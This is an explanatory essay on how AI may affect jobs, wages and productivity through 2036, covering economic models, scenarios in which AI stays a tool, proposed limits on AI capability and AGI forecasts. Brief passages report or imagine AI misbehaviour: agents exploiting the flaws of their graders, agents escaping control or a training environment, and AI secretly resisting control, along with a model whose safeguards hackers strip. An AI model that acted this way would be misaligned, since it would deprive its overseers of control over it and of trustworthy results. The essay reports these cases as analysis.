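The share of work that involves AI would have to grow about 3-fold between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 to reach the modest scenario, 9-fold to reach the substantial one and 21-fold to reach the extreme one. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' surveys increased their use of AI from 1.5 to 2.1 hours a week in roughly seven months. If their use kept growing by the same percentage every seven months, it would rise seven- or eightfold by 2030, a little short of the substantial scenario. This is a rough guide, since fast early growth seldom lasts and hours of use leave out much of what agents do.

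The model's starting point may also be wrong. American employees report using AI for about 4.5% of their working week, three times the 1.4% in the model. If hours are the better measure, AI use has already reached the modest scenario's 4%. That scenario implies a productivity gain of about 0.7%, more than twice what executives reported for the past three years. Either AI helps less in ordinary firms than the model assumes, or much of the time people spend using it doesn't replace time on their main tasks.

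The 35–57% gains in the two milder scenarios are in line with field trials. The 123% gain in the extreme scenario is further from the evidence. Some programmers have doubled the number of changes they submit, but releases of finished software have grown much less.

The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, and ran at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. Under the paper's formulas, if one new task appeared for every two automated and the other extreme assumptions stayed the same, the labour share would be about 55% instead of 45%, before allowing for the time people take to find new jobs. Two-thirds of the fall in the labour share therefore depends on assuming that no new tasks appear, which would be a break from the 1947–2017 record. AI might cause such a break if it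 could learn new tasks as fast as people invent them, but today's models can't keep learning on the job.

The unemployment figure is sensitive to how quickly pay adjusts. The main version assumes that cognitive workers' pay closes half the gap each year between its present level and the level at which everyone would have a job. Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with other speeds:

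| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The prediction that nearly one in five cognitive workers will be unemployed is much less certain than the prediction that cognitive workers will lose a lot in some way.

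Wages also depend on how easily the supply of capital can grow. If investors are slow to build data centres and other equipment, machines become scarce and their owners can charge more. In a version of the model with a much less responsive supply of capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% lower than it would be without AI. It is 10% higher in the main version, and 30% higher with unlimited capital at today's rate of return. Workers do better when machines are easier to build, because most of the gains then reach people through cheaper goods.

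The model leaves out some things that would make the disruption worse. It assumes that laid-off workers keep spending as before, so their layoffs don't lead to others, and that a former accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. It also omits advances in robots, which could undo the 34% gain for workers outside the cognitive occupations. In the model, AI's effect on research adds very little by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says recursive self-improvement would probably drive the extreme scenario, but the economists assume this acceleration when they choose how capable AI becomes, so the scenario is not evidence that it will happen.

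#### Extending the curves to 2036

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. Their assumptions about AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves, however, and it is easy to extend these by six years:

| Scenario | Work that involves AI, 2030 | Work where AI replaces the worker, 2030 | Work that involves AI, 2036 | Work where AI replaces the worker, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
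| Modest | 4% | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| Substantial | 12% | 9% | 51% | 38% |
| Extreme | 30% | 27% | 62% | 56% |

AI does not do most of the economy's work by 2030 in any scenario. By 2036, it would replace people in more than half of today's work only in the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario, it would be involved in about half of all work and more than 80% of cognitive work, though it would be assisting a person a quarter of the time.

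The 2036 figures are less reliable than those for 2030. The model assumes that people will eventually use AI for every instance of every cognitive task, and its curves level off only at that point. If people always do some of this work, because the law requires a person or clients insist on one, the curves would level off sooner.

### What happens to pay if AI can do nearly everything?

In the example with ten tasks, AI costs nothing, so nobody can charge for it and all the output goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. When AI does nine of the tasks and all ten workers share the last one, average pay is 100 times what it was. Once AI can also do the last task, no employer will pay a person more than the AI costs. Pay could therefore rise while some essential work still needs people, then drop once none does.

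Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where pay would end up in an economy with AGI, defined as AI that makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the equations in Restrepo's slides, each kind of work needs a certain amount of computing to replace an hour of a person's work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes two units of computing, and each unit would earn $15 in its best other use, a bookkeeper can't earn more than $30 an hour. A bookkeeping program that needed only one unit would cut the limit to $15. But if every kind of work needed half as much computing, each unit would be worth twice as much and the limit would stay at $30.

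Suppose all the people in a country can do as much work as 100 units of computing. If the country also has 100 units of computing, it produces 200 units of output and workers earn half of it. With 900 units of computing, it produces 1,000 and workers earn 10%. With 9,900, it produces 10,000 and workers earn 1%. Workers' total pay is the same in all three cases, but their share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. In the last case, output would fall by only 1% if everybody stopped working.

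Restrepo also separates work that growth depends on from work that it doesn't. The economy eventually automates all of the first kind, but may leave some of the second to people because the computing is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that much of today's work might never be automated for this reason. The same limit on pay still applies to this work, because employers would leave a job to a person only if the person cost less than the computing.

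Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that these predictions are about a world with AGI and abundant computing. That world would also need enough capable robots, since much valuable work is physical. It is unlikely to exist by 2036 even if AI can do all desk work by then, so weak links are probably the better guide to average pay over the next decade. Cognitive workers could still reach Restrepo's limit much sooner than plumbers.

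#### Work that people want a person to do

Restrepo's limit applies only where buyers consider a machine's work as good as a person's. Jones suggests that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as art, music and sport. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but audiences still watch humans play because they value something computing can't reproduce.

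In a rich enough economy, spending a small share of income on human work could support high wages. Workers now earn about 60% of GDP. If GDP were ten times as large and people spent 6% of it on work they wanted a person to do, that spending alone would equal today's entire wage bill. At 10%, workers would earn two-thirds more than they do now, and at 1% they would earn a sixth of what they earn now. A few musicians and athletes might take most of the money, though. Care, teaching and hospitality employ far more people, but it is unclear how many customers would pay extra for a human waiter if a robot were cheaper and just as good.

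New tasks would give people work until AI learned to do them. If new tasks equal to 2% of all work appeared each year and AI took ten years to learn each one, people would always have about 20% of the work. If AI took only one year, they would have about 2%.

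## What would a world look like in which AI stays a tool?

AI could stay a tool if its abilities level off, organisations are slow to hand it work, or societies decide to keep it under close human direction. In each case, people would still do most physical work, and office workers would spend much of their time telling AI what to do and checking the results. Employers might need far fewer office workers, because AI can do more than half of the tasks in an office while remaining a tool.

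### Three ways AI could stay a tool

In a world where AI stays a tool, its abilities would have to level off before it could do whole jobs. For that to happen, extra computing power and data would have to stop bringing much improvement, and researchers would have to fail to find a better method. Even then, companies could get more out of the models they already had. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) points out that new ways of building AI into products could bring gains even if progress slowed significantly.

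AI could also keep improving while firms, courts and professions take decades to change how they work. Slow adoption would keep AI a tool until 2036 only if cautious firms could survive alongside rivals that let agents run whole departments, and if the remaining obstacles were ones that AI can't remove, such as a law that requires a person's signature.

A deliberate choice to keep AI a tool could work even if AI were very capable and firms were eager to use it. But the rules would have to hold when breaking them was profitable, and in enough countries that the work didn't move abroad. Somebody would have to define what AI may do without approval, detect violations and punish them. An essay in Prospect magazine argues that building AGI instead of tools for people is a choice, although almost everyone in the industry treats AGI as inevitable.

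These routes would probably keep AI a tool for different lengths of time. One discovery could end a plateau within months. Slow adoption gradually speeds up as firms learn, and a government can repeal a rule or stop enforcing it. The routes can also reinforce each other, since a plateau would give legislators time to write rules before the next advance.

### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science worked with experts to write five scenarios for 2030. They differ in six respects, including how capable AI becomes, how much freedom firms give it and how many jobs it replaces. The office doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

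| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What office workers do | Is AI still a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Well-defined digital tasks, with some human help | Run several agents and check on them | Yes |
| Open Frontier | The same | The same, but firms often give agents wide access | Partly, since some agents escape control |
| Augmented Growth | Most tasks of a remote worker | Set goals, review results and deal with people | Yes, for most tasks |
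| Transformation Economy | The same | Approve major decisions and seldom overrule AI | No |
| Take-Off | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than experts | Depend on AI that secretly resists control | No |

Even Slow Burn, the least dramatic scenario, involves a lot of change. AI progress slows after 2028, but by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and works about as well as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. Job losses mostly affect junior and routine roles, with software engineering, customer service and accountancy among the hardest hit. Robots do repetitive jobs in factories and little else.

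Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most informative scenarios to compare because AI has almost the same abilities in both. It can finish projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a person, and competition from new AI-run firms pushes older firms to accept the legal risks. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work.

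Augmented Growth looks fragile because technology companies are spending enormous sums to end the shortage of computing power. The Government Office for Science itself warns that the legal and social reasons for keeping people involved may apply to fewer and fewer occupations by 2040. Workers in this scenario also lose some of their skills, and many can't do their jobs when AI fails, so their supervision would become less useful each year even if the law still required it.

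The office left UK government policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. The scenarios are therefore more useful for thinking about plateaus and slow adoption than about a deliberate choice to keep AI a tool. They come closest to such a choice in Augmented Growth, where allied countries agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents.

### A plateau that should have begun by now

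*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes a scenario in which AI progress plateaus, year by year to 2029. By late 2025, accountants use AI agents daily to reconcile financial statements, but general-purpose agents lose track of long jobs. AI companies run out of good text to train on. They train agents with software that marks the results, and the agents learn to exploit its flaws. By late 2026, investors have lost interest in ever-larger models, and developers concentrate on small, cheap ones that run on phones.

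In one scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI stakes its future early in 2027 on a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash and many start-ups fail. But the existing products remain popular, doctors learn to cross-check AI's diagnoses, and by 2029 people regard AI as one tool among many. In the other ending, the gamble succeeds. Another company soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers remove its safeguards and use it to attack retailers and local governments.

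The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating the scenario in April 2025, and its timing already looks wrong because, in late 2026, progress at Anthropic has sped up and one of the largest investment booms in American history is under way. In the scenario, skills AI learns from automatically marked tasks carry over poorly to other work, and that part has held up better. AI is still much weaker at open-ended research than at tasks software can check, so its progress on open-ended research could yet stall.

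A plateau that began in 2028 would start from a higher level than Özcan and colleagues imagined. Even if the best models stayed the same from 2028 to 2035, AI could easily do more of the economy's work by the end of that period, because firms would have seven years to reorganise around those models without worrying that next year's model would make their changes obsolete.

### Choosing tools

*AI Pathways* is the most developed scenario in which people deliberately keep AI a tool. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published it in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts including the economist Anton Korinek. It describes a world in 2035 that has chosen to develop "Tool AI", meaning advanced systems that people can control and that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. These systems are often limited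 to one field.

Anthony Aguirre, another of the experts, gives a more exact definition in the essay *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The essay rates AI on autonomy, generality and capability, and treats systems that are high in all three as rivals to people. Tools fall short on at least one. A bot that bids in auctions acts alone but can do nothing else, and a small language model can discuss anything but isn't very capable. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but only in that narrow field.

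Aguirre argues that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AGI. That is plausible for new medicines, since a research programme can combine many narrow tools, but less plausible for cheap labour. An office manager might deal with a broken printer, a late delivery and a quarrel over holidays in one day. Even with a separate tool for each, somebody would still have to notice the problem and choose the tool. Limiting AI to narrow tools would protect that person's job, but employers would miss out on much of the saving they hope for because they would still be paying a salary.

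In *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, a Future of Life Institute podcast, Aguirre names several conditions for a future in which AI stays a tool. Developers would be liable for harm, some systems would have restricted access, and outside safeguards would back up those built into the AI. Countries would also have to cooperate.

Foresight's scenario includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Petrini and Erkers evidently don't expect wages alone to spread the gains, even in a world where AI assists people.

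Another tension is how long the arrangement should last. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. But one of the two authors said, in a discussion below the Foresight Institute's announcement, that people mostly saw it as an interim solution that would leave open the option of building AGI later. A commenter there had run a survey on the same forum in which only one of 39 respondents favoured banning AI agents, although the question implied a permanent ban.

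Foresight and the forecasting site Metaculus also wrote questions about milestones in the scenario, and these questions remain open until 2030. Good milestones are hard to choose. In June 2026, the 11 forecasters on a separate Metaculus question gave a 6% chance that employment in US finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. But if employment fell by 0.5% every month for three years, about a sixth of the jobs would disappear and the answer would still be no.

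### An accountant in 2030 and 2035

Suppose a practice has ten accountants, who each work 1,800 hours a year, and 200 small businesses as clients. The hours in this table are invented, but they show what could happen if AI became steadily more useful and the accountants stayed in charge:

| Hours per client each year | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing accounts and tax returns | 60 | 10 | 3 |
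| Checking them | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| Advising the client and signing | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 45 | 30 |
| Accountants needed for 200 clients | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |

In 2030, an accountant arrives at work to find that AI agents have matched the bank payments to invoices, drafted three tax returns and listed 40 entries they couldn't classify. She has to decide whether a director's trip to Lisbon was business or a holiday, so she phones the client. Checking takes longer than in 2026 because she didn't prepare the figures herself and the agents' mistakes look plausible.

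By 2035, other software catches most of those mistakes. She checks a sample of the entries and spends more time with clients, who want advice about a loan or selling the business. But the practice stopped hiring trainees in 2028, and nobody under 35 has prepared accounts by hand. It isn't clear who will be able to check the agents' work when she retires.

AI is a tool throughout, because the accountant chooses the tasks, checks the results and signs the return. Yet by 2030 it has taken over 50 of the 90 hours that each client used to require. To keep all ten accountants busy, the practice would need 400 clients in 2030 and 600 in 2035. Lower fees might attract businesses that now do their own books, but practices can't all triple their clients unless the market triples.

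If AI's abilities levelled off in 2028, the practice might look much the same in 2035 as in 2030. If adoption were slow, it might not reach the 2030 figures until 2035. If the law required a qualified person to review every entry, checking might never take less than 25 hours, and five accountants would keep their jobs as long as the law stayed in force.

#### Supervision as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this across the economy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, people and organisations remain in control of AI far more advanced than today's, and controlling it takes up a growing share of people's jobs. This work includes specifying what a system should do, limiting what it can access, monitoring it and checking its results. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution. As machines took over manual labour, operating and maintaining them became a large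 part of human work.

One difficulty is that supervising work usually takes fewer people than doing it. Factories that installed machines kept their staff only when they sold much more, and the accountants would likewise keep their jobs only if they sold much more work. This scenario also requires human judgement to improve on what AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. But Metaculus forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030.

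A supervisor doesn't have to be better than the AI at everything. A client who commissions a house knows less about building than the architect but can still say what the house is for, reject a design and refuse to pay. This control works as long as the client can recognise a bad result, which is easier with a house than with an investment strategy.

### From advice to services

The idea that machines should serve human judgement is older than most AI technology. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* recounts that in 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. Licklider thought of this partnership as an interim stage and guessed that it might last 10 years or 500.

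Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the term "tool AI" into the debate about AI risk in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The Singularity Institute was warning that an advanced AI would pursue its goals by acting in the world. Karnofsky replied that most software doesn't work that way. Google Maps calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A far more capable AI could likewise work out the best plan for curing a disease, explain it, and leave people to carry it out.

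In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler replaced this single adviser with many AI services. Each would do a defined task, such as translating a book or designing a chip, with a fixed budget and deadline. Some would develop new services. Drexler argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need lasting goals of its own. Unlike Karnofsky's adviser, a service can act in the world, so people have to control it by limiting its task, time and resources.

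### Does competition favour AI that acts alone?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The economic argument is that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read it, so a company that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper. The technical argument is that an AI that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and which line of thought to drop will learn more and reach better answers than one that only analyses what people give it. Gwern concluded that agents would outdo tools even at giving advice.

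The technical argument has held up well. Much of AI's recent progress has come from models that learn by trial and error, reason at length before answering, and test their own code by running it. The economic argument depends on how much mistakes cost.

Suppose an AI proposes payments and a person spends a minute, costing $1, checking each one. The AI gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the person catches nine mistakes in ten. Each check prevents 0.0009 mistakes on average, so checking saves money only if a mistake costs more than $1/0.0009, about $1,100. If the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, checking would save money only if a mistake cost more than about $11,000.

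AI's unreliability therefore gives companies a good reason to keep people in charge today, but that reason weakens as models improve. Liability can partly offset this. If a wrong payment does $5,000 of damage to somebody else, a company that doesn't have to compensate them gains nothing by checking payments. If it must compensate them, checking is worthwhile with today's AI but not with the more reliable one. Triple damages would make it worthwhile again. But liability has little effect on a company that is too poor to pay or beyond the reach of the courts.

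Regulators could require a person to approve an AI's actions, however much that costs, but the approval could become a formality. An employee who checks one payment a minute approves 480 in an eight-hour day. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, the employee comes across a mistake about once every two days. Few people would still be reading carefully after a month.

These replies are strongest in fields such as surgery, auditing and aviation, where mistakes are serious and customers want someone to blame. They are weak in advertising, customer service and most programming, where mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. Gwern is probably right about those fields, which employ a lot of people.

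#### Have agents already settled the question?

In programming, agents that write, run and fix code have displaced AI that only gives advice. At Anthropic, these agents work many more hours than the staff do. Elsewhere, workers still use AI for only about two hours a week, so most occupations haven't yet had to choose between AI that gives advice and AI that does the work.

Much of today's agent use also resembles Drexler's services. A programmer chooses a task, gives an agent the files and perhaps a spending limit, and answers for the result. The agent stops when it has finished. Whether AI stays a tool depends on how many decisions people leave to agents and how carefully they check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to track this at AI companies, since one of its three measures is how well people oversee agents'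 actions. Similar measurements from banks and hospitals would be better evidence than the number of agents they use.

OpenAI has become more cautious about full automation. In 2025 it aimed to have an AI that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki now expect AI to do a significant fraction of the research by then, alongside the company's researchers. They present this as a better future for society, but the earlier goal may have been too ambitious.

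At the other extreme, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents with no owner that could earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such agents would not be tools, because no person would choose their tasks or be responsible for what they did.

### Agreements to limit AI

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

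Pachocki had called for shared limits about a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. He suggested perplexity as a common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. If that probability is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

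According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen if one did not. The education researcher Stephen Downes considers it a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*), which is a fair description of the text so far. But Constantin also reports that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after one of its agents escaped from its closed training environment. If so, a company can hold back for a while on its own, though OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

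Anthropic replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores what models learn in the later stage of training by trial and error. The Japanese site oaoage, in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists examples from OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

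| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was more capable. Kaplan adds that companies could alter a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. A limit on loss might also push them to train more by trial and error, which could be more dangerous. According to oaoage, Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to cheat but also harder for companies to agree on.

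Neither company's proposal would necessarily keep people in their jobs. Altman and Brockman suggest limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, so an AI could do nearly all desk work without reaching the limit. A model below the limit could also run unattended, because a cap on ability doesn't require anyone to approve what the AI does. These agreements are meant to keep people in control of very powerful AI. Keeping AI a tool at work would take other rules, such as the liability and approval requirements that might apply to the accountant.

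In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues for holding AI back by agreement. Under the strictest kind of agreement, the US and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, track chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The result would be a deliberate plateau, with people keeping the AI they already had. The research ban matters because a cap on computing power alone would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a company under the same cap could train a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start.

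## What do forecasters expect, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

The typical economist expects AI to change American growth and employment only slightly by 2030. Most employees at Anthropic expect AI to be able to do at least four-fifths of their own jobs by then. Over the past two years, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow but correctly predicted that the wider economy would barely change. Nobody has a track record of forecasting what happens once AI can do most desk work, so all of these numbers are rough.

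### What economists expect

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. It has answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

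| Scenario | What software can do | What robots can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
| Rapid | Outdo all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks | Help in any home or factory | 14% |

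An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents then made four forecasts of the economy, one with all their uncertainty about AI included and one assuming each of the three scenarios. These are the economists' median answers, with and without the assumption of rapid progress:

| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050, if progress is rapid |
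|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults who have a job or are looking for one | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.4% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |

A growth rate of 2.5% is slightly above most official projections, which are close to 2%. In explaining their forecasts, economists cited an ageing population, shortages of power and chips, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Ageing also accounts for much of the expected fall in the workforce. Economists expect 59% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a further four percentage points fewer, or roughly 10 million people, if it is rapid.

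The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether AI will remain a tool. Even if AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, economists think people would use it in only a quarter of their working hours. Assuming a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 answers, people would use AI in 19% of their working hours in 2036, or 36% with rapid progress, so they would still do most of their work without its help. But hours of use leave out much of what agents do, so AI could be doing a larger share of the work than these percentages.

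Economists are much less sure about the effects of rapid AI progress than their median forecasts suggest. Karger and colleagues report that, if progress is rapid, economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%, and their range for the share of adults in the labour force runs from 45.5% to 61%.

The 14% is the economists' chance for the rapid scenario by 2030, which requires robots that can help in any home or factory as well as AI that can do most desk work. If software could do nearly all desk work but robots still did laundry poorly, many judges would probably call that moderate progress. The economists' chance for desk work alone must therefore be higher than 14%, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

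The answers are also out of date. Respondents gave them between October 2025 and February 2026, before AI could finish week-long programming tasks or solve a Millennium Prize problem. The best systems are approaching the programming part of the moderate scenario four years early, although they succeed on only about half of such tasks and real freelance jobs are messier. Economists would probably give rapid progress a higher chance today, but that might not change their growth forecasts much. Going by the medians, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast for 2030 only from 2.5% to 3.3%.

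### What people expect AI to do in their own jobs

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the American public and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees took part.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
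| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task suited to AI now takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Both groups could be partly right, because Anthropic's staff mostly do desk work, much of it programming, while American workers include bus drivers and nurses. Suppose AI could do 75% of the work in jobs that people can do entirely from home, which are about 37% of US jobs, and none of the work in other jobs. The average across all workers would be 0.37 × 75%, or about 28%, which is what American workers expect.

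The match is partly a coincidence. If people in those jobs shared the views of Anthropic's staff, at least 18% of all American workers would expect AI to be able to do 80% of their job, but only 5% do. American desk workers evidently expect much less than Anthropic's staff. The staff have used models that the public hasn't seen, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many own shares in it.

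The two groups differ far less on what AI would do to employment. In both groups, people who expect AI to be able to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong. The question about their own jobs is only about what AI will be able to do, so someone can expect AI to be able to do 80% of their job in 2030 and still expect to have that job.

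The Korean summary also reports that when the answers are put into Anthropic's economic model, they imply GDP growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median American adult and 17.1% for the median employee. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys used different people and took place months apart, but that probably doesn't explain why the model's figure for American adults is more than twice the public's direct forecast. Either people don't work out what their expectations about AI would mean for the economy, or the model overstates how easily AI's abilities turn into output. The slow spread of AI so far suggests that the model is at least part of the problem.

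### When do AI leaders expect AGI?

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, published in October 2026, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which would be between late 2028 and late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

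Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is much less demanding because it only has to match what most people can do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that in November Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Both forecasts could easily come true, since one AI might handle ordinary cognitive tasks in 2027 and another might be able to rediscover relativity in 2029.

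AI could do most desk work years before it passed Hassabis's test, because hardly any job requires a discovery like general relativity. It could also reach Legg's milestone before it could do most desk work, since much of that work takes skills most people lack. Neither forecast covers physical work or how soon employers would use such a system.

Other forecasts don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody can grade that prediction without a definition. The report did grade its ten predictions from the previous year, and found that two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

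The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters repeatedly over three years, defines AGI as AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents that round, which also took place before the summer's advances.

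These forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. A stricter definition gives a later date, but it can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project uses an even stricter standard, that AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and still gives a 35–65% chance that this will happen before 2028.

### Same ability, different outcome

People can also agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about whether AI will do most of the work. The chance that it will is the product of two others:

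chance AI does most work = chance it can × chance people use it that way if it can

The figures below are invented for illustration:

| View | AI can do most work by 2036 | People then use it that way by 2036 | AI does most work by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable, but adoption slow | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| AI will be capable, and adoption fast | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| AI probably won't be capable | 10% | 70% | 7% |

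Two of these people forecast 7% for opposite reasons, and they would appear to agree in a poll that asked only about the outcome. Better AI would not bring the two who already agree on what AI will be able to do closer together. If both saw a new model and raised their estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do most work to 90%, their forecasts would rise to 9% and 63%, and the gap between them would grow from 42 percentage points to 54. Evidence about what firms do with capable AI would do more to narrow that gap.

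The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about the pace of progress. Sacher and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared Anthropic's staff with the public. The two groups differed greatly in their views of AI's ability, but much less on what that ability would mean for unemployment.

Much of this is probably due to who answered the surveys. In every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed, the middle half of respondents put the chance of rapid progress between 5% and 25%, so they disagreed little about it. Anthropic's survey included more than a thousand people who expect very fast progress. If the economists' survey had included such people, beliefs about AI's abilities would probably have explained more of the disagreement.

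### How accurate have recent forecasts been?

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
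| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now (most forecasters) | Small | Small |

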